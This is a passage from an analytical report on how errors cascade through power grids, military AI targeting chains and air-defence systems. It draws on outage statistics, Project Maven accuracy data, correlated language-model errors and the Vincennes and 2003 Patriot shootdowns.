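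Dobson and colleagues used a simpler model to relate λ to the load that failures shift onto other components. Every component starts with a random load, and each failure adds the same small amount to all the others. In a large system, λ is roughly the number of components times this added load divided by the range of starting loads. With 1,000 components and an added load of 0.09 percent of the range, λ is about 0.9.

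They also argue that λ rises with the overall load. It must be below 1 in an idle system and above 1 when every component is at its limit, so there is a critical load somewhere in between. They propose that operators keep λ under a chosen maximum below 1. Operators then don't have to foresee each possible sequence of failures, but they do have to run the system below its full capacity, which costs money.

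### Estimates from real outages

Researchers can estimate λ from the outage reports that owners of transmission lines in the United States have to file. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, studied 8,864 automatic outages that one North American utility recorded over ten years. They started a new cascade whenever more than an hour passed without an outage, and a new stage within a cascade after any gap of more than a minute. This gave 5,227 cascades. The 6,254 outages at stage 0 led to 1,143 at stage 1, so λ for this first step was 0.18.

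The ratio then rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 over the next three stages and levelled off at roughly 0.75. The average of 0.29 over all stages is misleading, because a constant λ of 0.29 would make a long cascade practically impossible, and the longest in the records had 110 stages. Once λ has reached 0.75, a single outage leads to about four in total. The rise suggests that early outages weaken the grid, though it may also reflect bad days on which λ was high from the start. A branching model with these rising values closely matched the observed distribution of cascade sizes. However, the values came from the same records, so the match is better evidence for the model's form than for its ability to predict.

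Timing alone cannot prove that one outage caused another. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, tested whether outages clustered by chance by giving 10,942 of them random times. The average λ fell from 0.28 to 0.08, so most of the clustering was not due to chance. But a storm that brings down several lines separately would still look like a cascade in such data.

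Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, estimated that 3.7 percent of cascades during storms have ten or more stages, compared with 0.4 percent at other times. He also calculated that estimating the chance of a large cascade to within a factor of 1.5 requires about 1,000 observed cascades. The utility had enough data for this because most of its cascades were single outages that did no harm.

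### Networks that depend on each other

A power station may need a communication network for its controls, while the computers in that network need electricity from power stations. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models how failures pass back and forth between two such networks. In the model, each node in network A is paired with one node in network B, and each depends on the other. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster of its own network.

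The process starts when some nodes in A fail at random and their partners in B fail with them. The losses split A into one large cluster and many fragments. The fragments stop working, and so do their partners in B. These losses split B, and its fragments take down more nodes in A. The failures continue until the two networks share a cluster that no longer breaks up, or until nothing is left.

A single random network whose nodes have *k* links on average keeps a large cluster as long as more than 1/*k* of its nodes still work. This is the branching condition again, since following links outward from a working node must lead, on average, to more than one new working node at each step. For two interdependent random networks with the same *k*, the threshold is about 2.46/*k*. If *k* is 4, one network alone keeps a large cluster until 75 percent of its nodes have failed, but the pair collapses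 once about 39 percent have failed.

The collapse is also much more abrupt. In a single network, the large cluster shrinks gradually to nothing as the threshold approaches. In the pair with *k* = 4, the shared cluster still contains about 31 percent of all nodes at the threshold, and losing slightly more nodes destroys it. Just past the threshold, the two networks can pass failures back and forth for many rounds, with only small losses in each, before the damage speeds up again. An operator who looked only at the latest round might think the cascade was dying out.

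Well-connected hubs normally help a single network survive random failures. Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs make interdependent networks more vulnerable to such failures, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. All these results assume that a node fails as soon as the node it depends on fails, with no battery or manual control to keep it running.

### Where simple network models mislead

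Electricity flows over all available paths, not just the shortest, according to their electrical properties, so the failure of one line may overload another far away. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters by removing nodes from models of 40 areas of the eastern US grid, at random or in order of importance. For each case they compared the loss of connections to generators, which depends only on the network's layout, with the size of the blackout in a simulation that included power flows.

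The correlation between the two measures was 0.48 overall and only 0.21 for random failures. Many disturbances that cut less than 10 percent of the connections caused very large blackouts. The measures agreed more on averages, as both showed that attacks on important nodes do more damage than random failures. The simulation was also a simplification, so the study shows that the two kinds of model disagree but doesn't prove how closely the better one matches a real blackout.

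Outage records count against models in which failures spread only to neighbours. A 2015 study by Dobson and colleagues found that the next outage in a cascade was on the same line 23 percent of the time, on a neighbouring line 17 percent of the time, and further away the other 60 percent. Half the time, the next outage was more than 100 miles away, measured along the lines.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, challenged the conclusion that dependence between networks is always harmful. They joined a model of the Polish grid to a communication network, disabled 5 percent of the nodes and varied how many grid nodes had a communication link. Where a link worked, a control centre could detect overloads and reduce supply or demand before more lines failed. More links made the grid more robust, even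 when a local power cut could also disable the communication equipment. More links made the grid less robust only in a version of this model where losing communication at a node immediately shut down its generators and cut off its customers. In a separate model based only on layout, the grid was most robust with no links.

Layout-only models include the harm that passes along a link but not the help. What a component does when its link fails therefore matters more than the number of links. But the control centre in these simulations always had correct measurements and chose the best action. The study does not test the effect of false data on the controller, which is the main worry with a mislabelled target.

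### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 pm in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The resulting *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the collapse to a combination of factors, mostly in voltage control. The blackout is a useful example of a large, fast cascade because investigators reconstructed it almost second by second, although it was not an AI failure and AI does not appear in the panel's diagram of root causes.

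The cascade involved reactive power, which moves back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. Voltage falls when plants absorb reactive power and rises when they absorb less. In the half hour before the blackout, operators damped two episodes of oscillation by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but these steps left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage.

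Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes what followed. From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Under Spanish rules they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of the high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW was lost near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW in several provinces within the next two seconds. Each loss further reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage at the remaining plants. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France had disconnected.

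The branching model fits the blackout only loosely. Each of the three large losses was bigger in megawatts than the one before, as expected if λ is above 1. But three losses are too few to estimate λ, and the model's assumption that failures act independently clearly does not hold, because every disconnection raised the voltage at other plants. The system weakened repeatedly, which resembles the rising λ in the outage records more than a constant λ.

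The load-redistribution model treats lighter loads as safer, so taking it literally would have misled operators in Spain, where lightly loaded lines helped to raise the voltage. The Czech grid incident of 4 July 2025 fits the model more closely. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) explains that a broken wire put a 400-kilovolt (kV) line out of service, generation then fell unexpectedly, and other lines became overloaded. The Spanish case still fits a more general version of the model, in which each failure moves other components closer to some limit. On that reading, the spare capacity α was close to zero, because Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some generators disconnected earlier than the rules permitted.

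The grid also had little spare capacity to control voltage. EPRI, a US electricity research institute, notes that fewer generating units able to control voltage were scheduled than on any other day recorded in 2025. Only about 58 percent of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch in the rest by hand and did not have time. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the cascade, because it was meant mainly for shortages of generation.

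Interdependence between power and communication networks does not seem to have driven the collapse. Voice communication failed at some companies, which slowed the restoration, but the grid had already gone down. The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors and better real-time data for operators. Both would tie the grid more closely to its control systems, broadly in line with Korkali and colleagues' results.

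### What a military estimate would need

Applying these models to a military network first requires a record of failures. A power line that disconnects leaves a timestamped entry, but a wrong identity in a track looks like a correct one until someone checks it against the real object. An analyst would have to know which entries were wrong, when each error appeared and which earlier error caused it.

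The analyst would also need a map of which programs and people use each output, including those who receive it informally, such as through a screenshot in a chat group. Such a map is difficult to make for AI systems even without military secrecy. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) lists mapping the dependencies between hardware, software, data, models and agents as an open research problem.

A single λ would not be enough for a targeting chain, because a wrong label, a wrong track and a false damage report have different effects. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) addresses a similar problem in power grids by replacing λ with a matrix. Each entry is the average number of failures of one kind caused by a single failure of another kind.

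In a chain without loops, errors stop at the last step, however much each step multiplies them. But the targeting chain has a loop, because damage reports help produce the next target list. Suppose, for illustration, that each false damage report adds an average of 1.5 wrong targets to the list, and each wrong target leads to an average of 0.6 false damage reports. Each trip round the loop then multiplies the errors by 0.9, so one false report leads to an average of ten, including the first. If staff had less time to check and the average number of false reports per wrong target rose to 0.7, the multiplier would be 1.05 and the errors would grow on average with each trip.

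No armed force has published the records needed to estimate such figures, so λ has not been measured for military networks. Civilian investigators also struggle to get data. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel still lacked some data from Spanish companies when it wrote its first report, five months after the event. Military records are harder to obtain, and they would cover a system that changes with each software update and an enemy who tries to cause errors. A value measured in a quiet exercise might be far too low for the first night of a war, much as the grid's cascades were longer during storms.

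An armed force could still measure part of this itself by inserting known false tracks in exercises and counting the further errors each one causes. If λ is around 0.9 and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the force would have to trace about 1,400 errors to estimate λ to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. The estimate would apply only to that version of the software, with those crews and at that pace of work.

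## Errors that AI components pass on and faults that many units share

The automatic controls at Three Mile Island could respond within seconds because a stopped pump is easy to detect. A learned component, however, usually keeps running when it makes a mistake. It produces a label in the normal format and at the normal speed, so the next program has nothing abnormal to react to. If it labels a fishing boat "missile boat", the entry in the track looks the same as it would for a real missile boat.

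Some failures of image models are visible. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, describes two of them. In Somalia, the first models assessed each video frame separately, so labels flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using the software. In later trials, sea spray on the lens of a drone boat could make a model lose the ship it was following. An operator who sees a flickering label or a lost track can look again, but a steady wrong label gives no such cue. Smoothing out the flicker makes a display easier to use but hides changes in the model's answer between frames.

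Even a correct output can lead to a wrong conclusion. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in October 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that people watching the video had missed, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two farm workers and maimed a third. The US military rejected the survivor's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but a vehicle detector cannot establish who is inside or what they intend.

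### Unfamiliar conditions and misplaced confidence

Distribution shift can make a learned component unreliable without stopping it. In 2021 a US Air Force general described an example, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When the testers switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right only about 25 percent of the time, although its reported confidence was 90 percent.

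A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches the share of correct answers. About 90 of every 100 labels with a score of 90 percent should be right, but in the Air Force test only about 25 were. A rule that sent low-confidence labels to an analyst and accepted the rest would probably have let most of the mistakes through.

Poor calibration in one component can also outweigh good evidence from another. Suppose a fusion program starts with even odds that a boat is hostile. The radar evidence, which is well calibrated, puts the chance at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. The camera model's score is 90 percent, or 9 to 1. If the program treats the two as independent, it multiplies the odds and gets 9 to 4, a 69 percent chance. If the camera score had been 25 percent, in line with the model's real accuracy, the combined odds would have been 1 to 12, or about 8 percent.

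### Maven's recognition accuracy

Finding military objects in satellite images is difficult even in familiar conditions. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's image work in 2023. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, compared the task with that of an automatic passport gate in an interview for The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*. A traveller's face fills about 80 percent of the gate's picture, while the object NGA has to identify fills about 0.02 percent of the image, and its owner may be trying to hide it.

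Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and recounted by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets* adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate dropped in other environments.

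The war in Ukraine had already exposed this weakness. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that Maven's models did not suit Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. US staff gathered more satellite images and asked technology companies to retrain the models overnight. The models then began to find vehicles in the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Engineers can often correct for a distribution shift, but only after someone notices it.

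The 2024 figures are out of date. CSIS says that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy figure. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving its models "to meet or exceed" human performance among the objectives Maven has helped with, so it is unclear whether the models have reached that level. In 2025, MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reported that the agency had accredited two image models, one of them Maven's, under new criteria for accuracy and reliability. The figures officials give are mostly about speed. Whitworth, for example, said that the delay in producing detections had fallen by 80 percent in a year.

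A weaker model can still help a stronger analyst if the two make different mistakes. In Somalia, a model spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. If the errors in the 2024 figures (40 percent for the model and 16 percent for the analyst) were independent, at least one of the two would be right about 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.40 × 0.16). When they disagreed, someone would still have to work out which one was right, and the benefit shrinks if the analyst tends to accept the model's label.

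A much higher accuracy figure would not by itself make a target list reliable. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) distinguishes recall, the share of real targets that a system labels correctly, from precision, the share of its target labels that are correct. Suppose 10,000 boats pass the harbour in a year and ten of them are missile boats. A model finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other boats. It labels 99 percent of all the boats correctly, but its target list contains nine missile boats and about 100 harmless boats, so its precision is about 8 percent.

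### When a score becomes a label

Most programs later in the chain need a definite input, so a score has to be converted into a label. Larwood and colleagues give the example of a system that shows a green light when a value is above 50 percent and a red light otherwise. Small fluctuations around 50 percent make the light change back and forth. The light is also the same at 51 percent as at 99 percent, so if a green light based on a value of 51 percent contradicts very reliable evidence from elsewhere, nothing in the data shows which deserves more weight.

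A good deal of doubt can be hidden when each stage of a system passes on a label without its probability. Suppose the harbour's software estimates a 70 percent chance that a vessel is a missile boat, a 70 percent chance that it belongs to the enemy and a 70 percent chance that it is the vessel that opened fire the day before. If these estimates are independent, the chance that all three are true is only about 34 percent. But if each stage passes on a label whenever its score is above 50 percent, the last program receives all three as facts, even though the complete description is probably wrong.

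Engineers can prevent the flickering light by adding hysteresis, which changes the label only when the score has moved well past the threshold. Larwood and colleagues note that one component with hysteresis can dampen the instability of the component before it, but that several unstable components in a row may amplify it. Hysteresis does not restore the lost score, which the later component can use only if the earlier one sends it along with the label.

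### Outputs that return as inputs

A fusion program may receive the same detection twice, once directly and once in a report from another command. If it treats the two as separate evidence, it counts one observation twice. Suppose a boat is equally likely to be hostile or not, and a detection favors hostile by 3 to 1. Counted once, the detection gives a 75 percent chance that the boat is hostile. Counting it twice raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 percent, and counting it three times raises them to 27 to 1, or 96 percent, even though nobody has observed the boat again.

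An AI system's outputs can also end up in its training data. NGA says that Maven has generated millions of data labels, and the agency wants its analysts to give the models more feedback. Their corrections should improve the models, but an analyst who approves a wrong label in a hurry may add that error to the next training set. The retrained model could then repeat the error with a higher confidence score, and a test scored against the same analysts' labels would count the error as correct.

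Retraining one model also changes the input to every program that relies on it. Suppose an image model often mistakes tractors for tanks, and a ranking program has learned to give little weight to tanks on farmland. Engineers then retrain the image model, and it stops confusing the two. The ranking program has not changed, so it now underrates real tanks on farmland. In this respect, the combined system is worse than before, even though the image model has improved.

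Such changes are becoming more frequent. In a 2023 exercise, the US Navy cut the time needed to update the models that recognise underwater targets from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Quick retraining helps when an enemy changes tactics, but it leaves less time to check how the updated model affects other software. People used Maven through more than 35 software tools in 2025, according to MeriTalk.

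### Five stages and the checks on them

Small error rates add up along a chain. If five stages are each right 98 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all five will be right about 90 percent of the time (0.98⁵). Out of 1,000 targets, at least one stage would make an error on about 96.

The assumption that errors are independent has a limited effect on the result. If all the errors fell on the same difficult targets, perhaps because of fog, 980 of the 1,000 targets would be free of error, compared with 900 if no two errors fell on the same target. The assumption that no later stage corrects an earlier stage's errors is more misleading.

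Later stages catch some errors. A tracking program can reject a fishing boat that appears to travel at 200 knots, a radar can contradict a camera, and an analyst can look at the original image. For the same reason, Whitworth wants several overlapping sources to support an identification. If two checks follow the chain and each independently catches 80 percent of the errors that reach it, the first reduces 96 errors to about 19, and the second leaves about 4.

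If half of the 96 errors come from an old database entry and both checks use that database, the checks will find no conflict and all 48 of these errors will pass. The checks reduce the other 48 to about 2, which leaves 50 errors in total, roughly 13 times as many as before. According to US Central Command's preliminary assessment, outdated intelligence maps were to blame for the strike on the school in Minab. Any number of checks against those maps could miss the same error, so adding another would create more work without improving protection.

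When several stages fail on the same target, fewer targets are wrong in total than if the stages fail on different ones, but when a stage and its check fail on the same target, the error gets through.

### Units that fail together

Duplicate equipment raises the same problem. Suppose a command post has two computers, and each has a 0.001 probability of failing during a mission. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.001², or one in a million. Reliability engineers correct this figure with the beta factor, β, the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause affecting both units. The probability that both fail is then approximately:

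β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 10 percent, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than 0.000001. Both computers fail together about once in ten thousand missions, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent. In this simple model, a third identical computer barely helps, because the shared cause disables it too. Halving β would cut the risk almost in half.

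One way to lower β is to have separate teams write different programs for the same job, an approach called N-version programming. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested it in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that had to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs.

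On average the programs failed on about 0.07 percent of the inputs, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed on the same input. There are 351 ways to choose two programs from 27, so independent failures at that average rate would have produced at most about 170 such cases. Programmers who had never worked together had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Separate versions can still help, since most failures affected only one program, but engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates to estimate how often versions will fail together.

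Researchers have returned to the question now that AI can write many versions of a program cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment on the original specification with 23 models and three programming languages. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers twelve models and 224 problems. It measures how much the programs differ in the way they are written, and separately whether they fail on the same inputs. This distinction matters because two programs can look quite different and still be based on the same misunderstanding of the task.

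The most familiar recent common-cause failure happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. It did not involve an AI error. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. They included machines at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres, which had little in common except the security product.

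CrowdStrike later explained that the new file used 21 input fields, while the software on the computers supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value in the last field, so tests had not revealed the mismatch. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally and staff had to repair them by hand. Backup computers that ran the same software did not help, because they had the same fault.

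The shared fault then caused cascading failures in the organisations it hit. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system could not keep up with the disruption. If a defective update to a widely used AI model caused normal-looking output instead of a crash, users might take much longer than 78 minutes to notice.

### Language models that make the same mistake

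The Pentagon has tried to end its dependence on one supplier of language models. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models on classified networks, although it is unclear which of them will be available in Maven. Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one withdraws, but it gives less protection against mistakes if the suppliers' models tend to be wrong about the same things, as recent measurements suggest.

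*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

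AI models are also all wrong on the same question much more often than they would be if their errors were independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions, and all 15 were wrong on 16 of them, or about 3 percent. If each model had been wrong half the time and the errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong together on about one question in 33,000. The paper also found that the usual measure, the average correlation between pairs of models, greatly understates how often the whole group is wrong.

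Such correlations make it possible to estimate how much a group adds. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two members, a group of *N* is worth about this many independent members:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation (ρ) of about 0.68 between copies of the same model. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together they did no better than one copy. Adding more copies would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent forecasters can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 here.

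*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from different companies made similar errors. Across 568 forecasts, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The OpenAI model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, but newer models may have the same problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. It also found stronger correlations between models that shared a developer or base architecture.

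These percentages are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each get ten wrong. Both are wrong on four questions, and on three of those they give the same wrong answer. When both are wrong, they agree 75 percent of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides the three matching answers by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong. That number is 16, so the result is 19 percent.

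All these studies used exam questions or forecasts, so the correlation could be lower or higher for military images. Attractive wrong options explain many of the shared errors on Colombian law, and a targeting system does not choose from a list of prepared answers. But an enemy can deliberately create attractive wrong answers, for example with decoys.

### Whether human crews vary more

Scharre argues that differences between people protect an armed force from mass failure. One person's mistake can kill many others, but he considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of people across a battlefield would make the same mistake. Identical weapons might, because a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them. He therefore urges armed forces to consider how much damage all weapons of one type could do if they failed together, even if each is less likely to err than a person.

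Conventional software already shows how many units can share a fault. Scharre recounts that eight US F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Tests had not revealed how the software would react to the crossing. Ships across the US Navy's Aegis fleet have also shared a defect.

Human crews are less varied than Scharre assumes. Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had similar reactors and instruments, and their crews made much the same mistake with the emergency water. At Three Mile Island, the mistake followed from the crew's training.

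Military doctrine can have the same effect. US Patriot crews went to Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. They therefore relied on automatic functions suited to such attacks, although the sky was soon full of friendly aircraft. In one of that year's fatal shootdowns, the operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny", according to a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses. An operator who does this repeats the machine's errors, so many such operators could all fail in the same way, as copies of the program could.

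The forecasting research gives a rough idea of how much less people share errors than copies of a model do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. At 0.2, ten people are equivalent to about 3.6 independent forecasters, compared with 1.4 for ten copies of one model. Even an unlimited number of such people would be equivalent to only five. Forecasters usually work alone and come from different backgrounds, so the errors of soldiers who share a manual, an instructor and a data feed may well be more correlated, closer to the level of model copies.

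Scharre's argument holds best when many identical systems meet the same unusual condition at once, as the F-22s did. Copies of a program that face different scenes through different sensors will not all fail together, though a snowstorm or a new type of decoy could affect every copy in a region. People who share a misconception usually act on it at different times, which leaves some chance to stop those who would act later. But shared software is easier to correct once engineers have found the fault, since one update can reach the whole fleet within days. By contrast, operators at Three Mile Island had not learned the lesson of Davis-Besse after 18 months.

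## How air defence systems came to shoot at friendly and civilian aircraft

Air defence accidents show in unusual detail how an identification error can pass from a sensor to a weapon. Investigators have traced three sets of shootdowns, in 1988, 2003 and 2024, to a mix of machine faults, design choices, human actions and chance. The systems involved, Aegis and Patriot, were both rule-based, and no machine-learning component is known to have contributed.

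### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Military aircraft also used the airport, and the airliner left 27 minutes late. Seven minutes after take-off, the cruiser hit it with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) established from the ship's data tapes that the airliner had climbed steadily, stayed inside its air corridor and sent a civilian identification (IFF) code.

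The misidentification of the airliner began with a single IFF signal. An operator had set the IFF equipment to interrogate aircraft around the airfield, and this setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away. The equipment then picked up a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The code may have come from an aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day. It appeared only once, but the operator announced an F-14. A sailor then checked the airline schedule and did not find the flight. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) blames this partly on the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

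Captain Will Rogers learned of the supposed fighter about four minutes before he decided to fire. The gun battle took most of his attention and left him less than a minute for the final decision. In that time his officers told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, when it was climbing past 12,000 feet.

Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, offers an explanation based on the way ships share tracks. Each ship numbers its tracks from its own block of four-digit numbers, so that every ship can refer to an aircraft in the same way. In Dotterway's reconstruction, which relies partly on interviews with Rogers, this happened:

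1. The Vincennes numbered the airliner 4474. The frigate USS Sides also detected it and eventually numbered it 4131, which was outside the frigate's own block.
2. Aegis matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. It gave the crew no alert.
3. A destroyer in the Gulf of Oman happened to give 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft, which was descending. A British ship passed this track on to the Vincennes.
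4. Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number and got the A-6's altitude and speed.

The ship's tapes support part of this account. They show someone calling up 4474 for five seconds at 10:22 local time and getting an aircraft 110 nautical miles away at 11,900 feet. The airliner was then about 20 miles away at roughly 10,000 feet, so someone on board looked at the wrong aircraft. But the official investigation found that Rogers received correct altitudes until about 10:23:45, at least 45 seconds later. The reassigned number may explain how a false altitude began to circulate, but not why one officer kept reporting a descent when his own console should have shown a climb.

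The official investigators attributed those reports mainly to stress. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort information to fit it. Another possibility is that an operator read out the aircraft's range, which was falling, and others mistook the figure for its altitude.

The displays made such a mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain could not show live altitude, and the smaller consoles showed the current altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper. *Machine Failing* recounts that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of the system.

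Such an indicator would have shown at once that the airliner was climbing, but it would not have prevented the confusion over track numbers. Anyone who called up 4474 would have seen a correct reading for a different aircraft, which was descending, and would have been more convinced that the airliner was descending.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they were unlikely to have settled Rogers's decision, since he would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft on that course as a possible attacker. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report might have been pivotal.

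The captain of the Sides saw that the aircraft was climbing gradually and giving off no fighter radar signals, and he correctly judged it to be an airliner. According to Cox, he did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its more advanced radar showed the situation more clearly.

The error also spread after the missiles hit. The cruiser reported to headquarters that the plane had been descending, which the ship's own tapes contradicted, and Crowe told the press that the plane had been diving, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later pointed out.

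| Link in the chain | Kind | Known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| The airliner left late from a shared airport | Chance event | The shared use, but not the delay |
| The IFF setting stayed on the airfield | Design choice and human act | Yes, operators had to move it by hand |
| The Sides used a number outside its block | Human act | Yes, the rules forbade it |
| Aegis changed the airliner's number without an alert | Design choice | Yes, it was a standard function |
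| Another ship reused 4474 | Chance event | No |
| The displays had no rate-of-change indicator | Design choice | Yes, since the 1970s |
| Officers passed on the descent without checking it | Human act | No |

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals and so would have been heading for the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

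The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those that Iraq might use. The criteria were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

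The Tornado did not answer the battery's IFF query. Investigators thought that the aircraft's IFF had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit did not always show. The coalition used an encrypted signal called Mode 4 and a simpler one called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, so it could not use that signal as a second check.

This may have been because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without it, the crew had to reach their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they also lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them.

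The inquiry listed eight contributing factors, but only one, the aircraft's IFF, was a broken part. For this reason, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) applies Nancy Leveson's approach to the accident and examines the controls that should have kept a friendly aircraft safe, such as flight routes and rules for firing.

An IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the main part of the war, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. If IFF had failed on one friendly flight in 500, a rate chosen for illustration, 82 flights and nine missiles would have given no reply, so only about one in ten of the tracks that did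 not reply would have been a missile. A track's speed and path can distinguish missiles from aircraft, but not if the criteria for a missile also fit an aircraft coming in to land.

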